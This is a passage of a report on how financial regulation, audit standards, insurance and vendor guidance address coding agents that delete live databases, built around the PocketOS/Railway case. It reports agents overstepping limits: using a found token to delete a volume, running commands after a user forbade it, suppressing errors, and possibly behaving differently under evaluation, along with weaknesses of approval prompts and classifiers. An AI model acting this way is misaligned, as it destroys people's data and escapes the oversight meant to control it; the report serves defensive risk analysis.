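A white paper from MAS and the industry also proposes checking and recording each of an AI agent's actions before it happens, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the action can then be denied, escalated, executed automatically or just observed. A bank could apply the same check to a command that deletes a table in a live database, but firms tested the idea on payments, wealth management, compliance and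 client advice, not on software work. An industry handbook from March 2026, which Rajah & Tann also describe, comes closer to coding agents with a case study on code generation.

In November 2026, MAS head Chia Der Jiun warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details for their financial accounts, because the safeguards were still too weak. Goh (2026) reports in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* that Chia wants banks to have a common "know your agent" system for checking an agent's identity and authority. The same reasoning applies to a bank's developer whose agent inherits a production login, but the warning was about customers.

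In the US, FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025 (Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). One risk is that an agent acts beyond its user's intended authority, which closely matches what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. FINRA also says agents may not fit firms' existing control frameworks (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*) and encourages firms to develop supervision specific to agents (Deschamps Marquis, *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices*). The report creates no new rules, but GRC Report expects FINRA's examinations to follow the themes of the oversight report (*FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*).

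UK authorities have focused on attackers. The FCA's *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*, issued with the Bank of England and the Treasury in May 2026, advises firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks. A firm that follows this advice may give more automated tools access to its live systems. The statement adds no new requirements, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI*. The same article reports that the FCA was gathering views for a publication on good and poor practice with AI. The Bank of England has made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. Its AI consortium plans a report that will cover agents, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

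In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also called for tighter controls on agents. It warned that their risks can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

| Guidance | How it applies to a coding agent's accident | Force |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | By implication, through rules on access, changes, data and backups | Binding law |
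| Basel principles and 2026 report | By implication, through change management | International principles and reference points |
| MAS guidelines | By implication, since they name AI agents in general | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 |
| FINRA report | By implication, through agents that exceed their authority | Regulator's guidance, with no new rules |
| UK joint statement | Only through general advice on recovery | Reminder of existing duties |

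### Audit standards

Companies outside finance often face similar questions from their customers. If the booking company wanted to sell to a large chain of clinics, the chain might ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a supplier's controls. The SOC 2 criteria cover access, including least privilege and separation of duties, and require a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, software and data. This list is broader than the one in DORA's rule on changes because it includes data.

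But a SOC 2 audit could miss an action that an agent takes directly. Auditors often test change management by sampling recorded changes and checking that each was approved. A command that an agent sends straight to a database may leave no change record, so it would not be in the sample.

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has controls for privileged access, backups, change management, and separating development, test and production environments. The last control would have addressed the shared database in the SaaStr case.

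ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same management approach to AI. It requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of the AI systems it develops or uses, which could prompt the booking company to check what its coding agent can access. However, each organisation defines the scope of its own certification, so a company could certify the AI features in its product and leave out its developers' tools.

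All three are voluntary, unless a customer makes one a condition of a contract.

### Whether insurance would pay

Cyber policies commonly cover the cost of restoring systems, lost business and legal fees. According to Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), this cover often depends on terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access". An agent may start with valid credentials and permission to use the system, so its mistake may not meet either definition.

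How the agent got into production could therefore affect a claim. At DataTalks.Club, the agent used its owner's access and he let the command run, so its actions would be hard to call unauthorised. PocketOS could at least have argued that its agent had no authority to use the stray token, though the token was valid. Some cyber policies also cover system failures that involve no attack, and that cover would suit both cases better.

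Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* raises the same problem, using the PocketOS deletion as its example. Railway recovered the data, so a claim would have been mainly for the weekend of disruption.

A deletion can also involve more than one policy. If the booking company lost its appointments, its cyber policy might cover the cost of restoring them. The clinics' claims for compensation might fall under its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers failures in a firm's products and services. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that insurers are narrowing their AI cover separately in each type of policy, which can leave some losses uncovered by any policy. Insurers may do this by changing a definition, which customers can more easily overlook than a new exclusion.

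Kovrr's *Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents?* (2026) reports that the organisation that writes standard policy forms introduced generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance on 1 January 2026. That type of policy mainly covers injury and damage to physical property, so the exclusions probably matter less for a deleted database than changes to cyber policies do. Some cyber insurers now cap payouts for AI losses, reportedly at close to a tenth of the policy limit in some cases, or about $200,000 on a $2 million policy. Others sell explicit AI cover and price it by how well a company documents its governance, which gives companies a financial reason to restrict their agents even where no law requires it.

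Insurers are also discussing exclusions for an agent that makes a costly decision while working as designed, according to Rooprai and Saini (2026). Some insurers may treat such a decision as a non-cyber event. An accident caused by a firm's own coding agent nearly fits this description, and such an exclusion could leave the firm with the whole loss.

Much recent attention has gone to agents that break into other companies. Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers considering whether a rogue agent counts as a cyber criminal. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* adds that no existing policy wording settles whether the developer or the user of an agent is liable when it harms a third party. Those questions fit the Hugging Face break-in, but not an agent that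 deletes its own company's database, since no break-in has occurred. The booking company would do better to ask its insurer, in writing and before any loss, whether its policy covers a deletion by its own agent using a valid login.

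## Where is the guidance silent or inconsistent, and is a separate category needed?

Five things had to go wrong for PocketOS to lose its data. The agent improvised after an error, it found a token, the token was too powerful, Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups the company could see were on the same volume. Published advice now addresses each of these failures. For example, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* tells customers to keep copies of a database away from the volume that holds it. But most of the advice consists of instructions that somebody has to remember, rather than enforced controls.

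| Link | Closest advice | Addressed to | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improvises | ASD: stop and refer uncertain cases to a person | Vendors and operators | Default setting, but the agent must notice that it is uncertain |
| It finds a token | OWASP: keep production credentials out of its reach | Developers | Instruction, which a sandbox can enforce |
| The token is too broad | Railway: choose the narrowest token that works | Customers and their agents | Instruction |
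| Deletion needs no confirmation | ASD: require a person's approval | Vendors and operators | Instruction to build an enforced control |
| Backups share the volume | Railway: export copies and store them elsewhere | Customers | Instruction |

### How well the advice fits each link

Al Hasan and Biswas found that agents that could not complete a task often changed the environment or suppressed the error instead of stopping. In one incident they collected, an agent trying to fix a connection error took production secrets from a local file and exposed them in an outside service's logs. They want tool makers to build in "safe-halt" behaviour, which makes an agent stop when it gets stuck.

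PocketOS used Cursor, which now asks for approval before running terminal commands by default, but describes the settings that relax this as "best-effort guardrails". Crane does not say which setting was on, so it is unclear whether anyone had a chance to refuse the deletion. Even limits that the product enforces can fail. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from making changes until the user approves. An agent had continued to run commands after its user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

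Cursor lets agents read and search files without approval, though customers can hide particular files. OWASP recommends hiding files that usually contain secrets, and warns that AI tools can still read files that git ignores. Neither measure would reliably hide a token in a file that nobody considered sensitive.

Anthropic's advice on this link is inconsistent. In its engineering account of auto mode, Anthropic gives the example of the classifier blocking an agent that searches for other tokens after a login error. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists reading a project's secrets file and "sending credentials to their matching API" among the actions allowed by default. The PocketOS agent sent a Railway token to Railway, the token's matching API. A separate rule against deleting resources should still have stopped it, but an agent that used a found token for something less obviously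 destructive might not be blocked.

Railway does not limit its API tokens by action, but it does have finer controls for OAuth, a system in which a user approves an application's access through a browser. Railway says OAuth access to a project or workspace comes in viewer, member and admin levels. However, in the forum thread *API token cannot perform service delete*, a Railway employee explained that personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely", so the check does not apply to the long-lived tokens that people leave in files.

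Other providers show that narrower tokens are practical, although broad tokens can become riskier with age. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* explains that a full-access token automatically covers new functions as the company adds them. A forgotten token could therefore become more powerful without anyone changing it.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, would not meet that requirement because an agent can type a name too. A code sent to someone's phone would be better. Railway chose to delay deletions instead. Railway also sells a feature called Guardrails, but Abdelwahab lists only two policies for it, both about exposing services to the internet.

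Holding an agent's changes for human review can prevent data loss. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a customer complained that Railway's own agent had erased a volume while investigating a crash. Railway's automated reply said the screenshots showed the removal as "Discarded", which meant Railway had never carried it out. This agent had also tried to fix a problem by deleting a volume, but the platform had staged the change for a person to review.

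Claude Code has a similar built-in limit for certain critical folders, but not for databases. According to Anthropic, no mode automatically approves the standard delete commands on those folders, not even the mode that skips nearly all other checks. Claude Code's default rules against deleting cloud resources apply only in auto mode, and the user can lift them. Those folders on a developer's own computer are therefore more firmly protected than their company's live database.

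Railway's guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. If a customer deletes a whole project, Railway says, only exported copies stored elsewhere survive. Yet its instructions for automating those copies begin with creating the storage in the same project. An account-wide token, like the one at PocketOS, could reach both the volume and the copies. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which would be safer.

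### Whether agents belong in production

OWASP tells developers to keep coding agents away from production credentials, and Supabase tells customers not to connect them to production. But AWS and Microsoft sell agents for live systems, and according to Crane, Railway was promoting its own connection for agents the day before PocketOS lost its data.

Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that managing a database is hard enough that people should be able to delegate it safely, and he rejects keeping agents out as the solution. He works at Prisma, which makes database tools.

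The two positions conflict less than they seem to. AWS and Microsoft sell agents whose access is designed for live systems, with dangerous actions blocked or subject to approval. OWASP is trying to stop coding agents from picking up production access in a development environment. An agent with temporary permission for one approved repair may well be safer than one that was never meant for production but runs where it can use a valid production token. Neither side explains when a company's coding agent should qualify for the kind of access that AWS and Microsoft have designed.

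The word "production" also causes confusion. Anthropic writes that Adobe, Nuro and other customers run auto mode "as their production default", meaning for everyday engineering work. The same article recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Elsewhere, Anthropic quotes a user whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. A reviewer could check those changes in the morning, but a command sent to a live database would already have run. A manager who reads only the headline could take it as approval for unattended work on live systems.

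### Relying on approval that people give by reflex

ASD and its partners recommend that a person approve any deletion of critical records by an agent. AWS is more doubtful about approval in general. It calls human review a secondary control and warns that reviewers will approve by reflex if every change is sent to them. But it also recommends human approval for most proposed code changes, and notes that one agent can produce dozens of them in an afternoon. A team that followed this advice could easily end up with the reflexive approval AWS warns about.

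Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that adding a person to an automated check may do very little. According to Anthropic, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and still let 110 through.

ASD's advice depends on people doing much better when requests are rare and explain what will be lost, which the experiment did not test.

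Many users also approve commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some approval prompts include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. The booking company could adopt ASD's rule and find that its developers had already removed most of the prompts. It would do better to require approval where developers cannot switch it off, such as in the cloud account.

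### Who is responsible

OWASP makes the developer who accepts and commits AI-written code responsible for it, and advises treating AI as "a tool, not a colleague". This is clear for committed code, but nobody at PocketOS committed code to delete the volume. ASD tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but doesn't say how to divide them between the organisation and its suppliers.

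Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility as the model's maker. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's system had carried out a valid request, as it would have for any automated script, but he accepted that Railway needed to change the system.

Makers of coding tools warn customers not to rely on the tools' automated checks alone. Cursor writes that its automated check, Auto-review, "is not a security boundary". Snowflake, which sells a data platform, gives the same warning about auto mode in its agent and tells customers not to make it their only control for sensitive environments. These warnings are accurate, but they leave the cloud platform and the customer to provide the security boundary. At PocketOS, the platform carried out any valid request, and Crane says he did not know that the token could delete a volume.

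It would be more useful to assign responsibility according to what each party can change:

- The model maker can train models to stop when they lack permission.
- The tool maker can block searches for credentials and require approval for destructive commands.
- The platform can offer narrow tokens and make deletions reversible.
- The customer can remove old tokens and keep a copy of its data that an agent cannot reach.

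This division would make it harder for one party to use another's mistake as an excuse for not fixing its own weaknesses. Who should pay for a loss would still depend on contracts and law.

### What the guidance leaves out

NIST has warned about orphaned credentials, but there is little advice on finding them before an agent comes across them. None of Crane's five demands concerns the stray token itself. ASD recommends keeping a registry of agents and their keys, and denying access to any unlisted key. The PocketOS token was valid and the company had created it deliberately, so a registry would have helped only if it recorded the token's purpose and something restricted the token to that purpose.

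AWS recommends scanning code for secrets in the deployment pipeline. This scan could find a token in a shared repository but would miss one that exists only on a laptop. The booking company would also have to search everything its agent can read, including the former contractor's script, and cancel any token it no longer needs.

**Recovery standards.** After waiting more than 30 hours to learn whether Railway could recover the data, Crane demanded that providers publish recovery commitments. Abdelwahab describes Railway's off-site disaster backups but does not promise that customers can use them or say how long recovery would take.

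Railway sensibly advises customers to test their backups by restoring one into a spare database and recording how long this takes and how old the backup is. It also offers point-in-time recovery, which can rebuild a database as it was at almost any moment in roughly the past four weeks. Unlike the 48-hour delay on volume deletions, this could undo a mistaken command inside the database. But customers have to switch it on, and it can't restore the database to a time before they did.

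Restoring data is also risky because, according to the same guide, restoring a volume backup removes any newer backups. An agent that tried to repair a database from an old backup could therefore destroy better ones, although Railway stages the restoration for review first.

**Incident reporting.** The same command had deleted another Railway customer's volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway changed the command only after Crane's post spread widely.

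A shared record of near misses and small losses might have exposed the weakness sooner. Al Hasan and Biswas note that safety-critical industries have long used incident databases to find hidden hazards. ASD recommends a method for investigating the causes of security incidents, but its advice on collecting and sharing information is mainly about malicious actors and their techniques. Outside regulated sectors such as finance, a company that accidentally deletes its own data may have no reason to tell others who could learn from it.

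**Tests before wider access.** ASD recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more access, but sets no pass mark. In the same guidance, it warns that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible", and notes that agents may behave differently under evaluation. ASD therefore recommends basing access decisions on tests that it considers unreliable.

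A short trial also can't rule out a low rate of harmful actions. Suppose the booking company supervises an agent for 200 tasks and sees no harmful action. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or three harmful actions in the next 200 tasks. A clean trial is a reason to give the agent more work, but not a good reason to let it delete appointments.

### The case against a separate category

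ASD and its Five Eyes partners make the broadest case against treating agents separately. They want organisations to handle AI within established security frameworks so that governance stays consistent and risk assessments cover the whole system. AWS similarly writes that unchecked code reaching production "isn't new", although agents amplify the problem. Amazon made a related argument about Kiro, blaming an overly broad role.

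Madden argues that these disasters "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures." His examples include an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by dropping 87 tables, and another that deleted a cloud database along with its snapshots. Prisma sells database tools, so it benefits if people see better tools as the solution.

There is strong evidence that familiar controls would have worked. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and separate databases would have protected SaaStr's live data. An enforced second approval might have stopped Kiro. At DataTalks.Club, a backup outside the reach of the developer's credentials would have made the data much easier to recover.

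People also cause such losses without an agent. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a Railway customer described accidentally replacing a production volume in May 2026. The reply explained that backups were optional and that the 48-hour grace period covered deleted volumes but not those the customer had wiped. A delay on deletion and a backup kept out of reach would help anyone who makes this mistake.

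Companies may still need a separate reminder about agents. The familiar controls were available in all four cases, but they had not been put in place, were incomplete or were easy to bypass. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Even ASD concedes that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

### The case for a separate category

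Supporters of separate treatment rely on four differences between agents and people, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

The speed of AI agents does not explain why any single deletion needs its own category. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) warns that one well-meaning mistake can delete a database and its backups "faster than humans can react". This happened at PocketOS, but the same command would have worked just as fast if a person had sent it. The DataTalks.Club deletion developed over about an hour, with an expert involved throughout. Speed is a better argument when applied to the total number of actions, since an agent that runs many more commands has more chances to make a serious mistake.

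**Improvisation.** Abdelwahab describes the best-supported difference, which is that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift. Such drift appears at PocketOS, in the deletion that Railway's own agent proposed, in Anthropic's internal incidents and in the reports that Al Hasan and Biswas collected. In tests, Qu and colleagues also found agents doing more than they were asked to in harmless requests. People improvise too, and nobody has published a direct comparison, so the evidence shows that agents improvise but not how much more often they do so than people.

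**Inherited identity.** Carrano (2026), in *Full Control Over Permissions, Welcome API Policy Tokens*, explains that a role that lets someone deploy an environment may also let them delete it. He considers this an acceptable compromise for a person, who can judge whether an action makes sense, but not for an agent. He wants the platform to guarantee that certain actions cannot happen. Carrano is head of product at Qovery, which is promoting tokens with finer limits.

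One reply is that Carrano says the same about other automated systems, so his argument distinguishes people from automation, not agents from ordinary scripts. However, a script normally uses only the permissions its author wrote commands for, while an agent may use any permission it has, including ones nobody expected it to need. Excess permissions are therefore more dangerous when given to an agent.

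Current advice on identity is also contradictory. ASD says every agent should have a distinct identity, and AWS recommends giving an agent's tools their own credentials instead of the developer's. But Railway tells coding agents on a user's computer to use its command-line tool, which runs under the user's login. An agent that followed Railway's instructions would act as its user, and Railway's records might not show whether the agent or the user deleted something.

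Security teams look for attackers and reliability teams look for faults in running systems, so both could miss an agent that misuses a valid credential by mistake. The documents support this concern. AWS wrote its framework for application security teams, and most of its controls apply before code reaches production.

Academic research had a similar gap. Al Hasan and Biswas identified 185 papers on the safety of AI-written code, published up to the end of 2025. None covered unauthorised destructive operations or agents bypassing access controls, although both were among the three most common failures in the bug reports. This is good evidence that researchers had overlooked the problem, but it does not show how companies divide the work. A company where one team handles both security and reliability might have no such gap.

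The two sides are partly arguing about different things. ASD opposes a separate discipline for AI security with its own frameworks, while the evidence on improvisation and inherited identity supports only a separate entry in the frameworks organisations already use. That entry would need a few specific controls, such as searching for stray tokens and giving each agent its own identity, alongside familiar ones such as backups.

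The booking company could record this as one line in its list of risks: "a coding agent changes or deletes live data by mistake". One person would own that risk, even though one colleague manages the cloud permissions and another chooses the coding tools. Neither colleague currently has a reason to look for the contractor's old token, but the risk's owner would.
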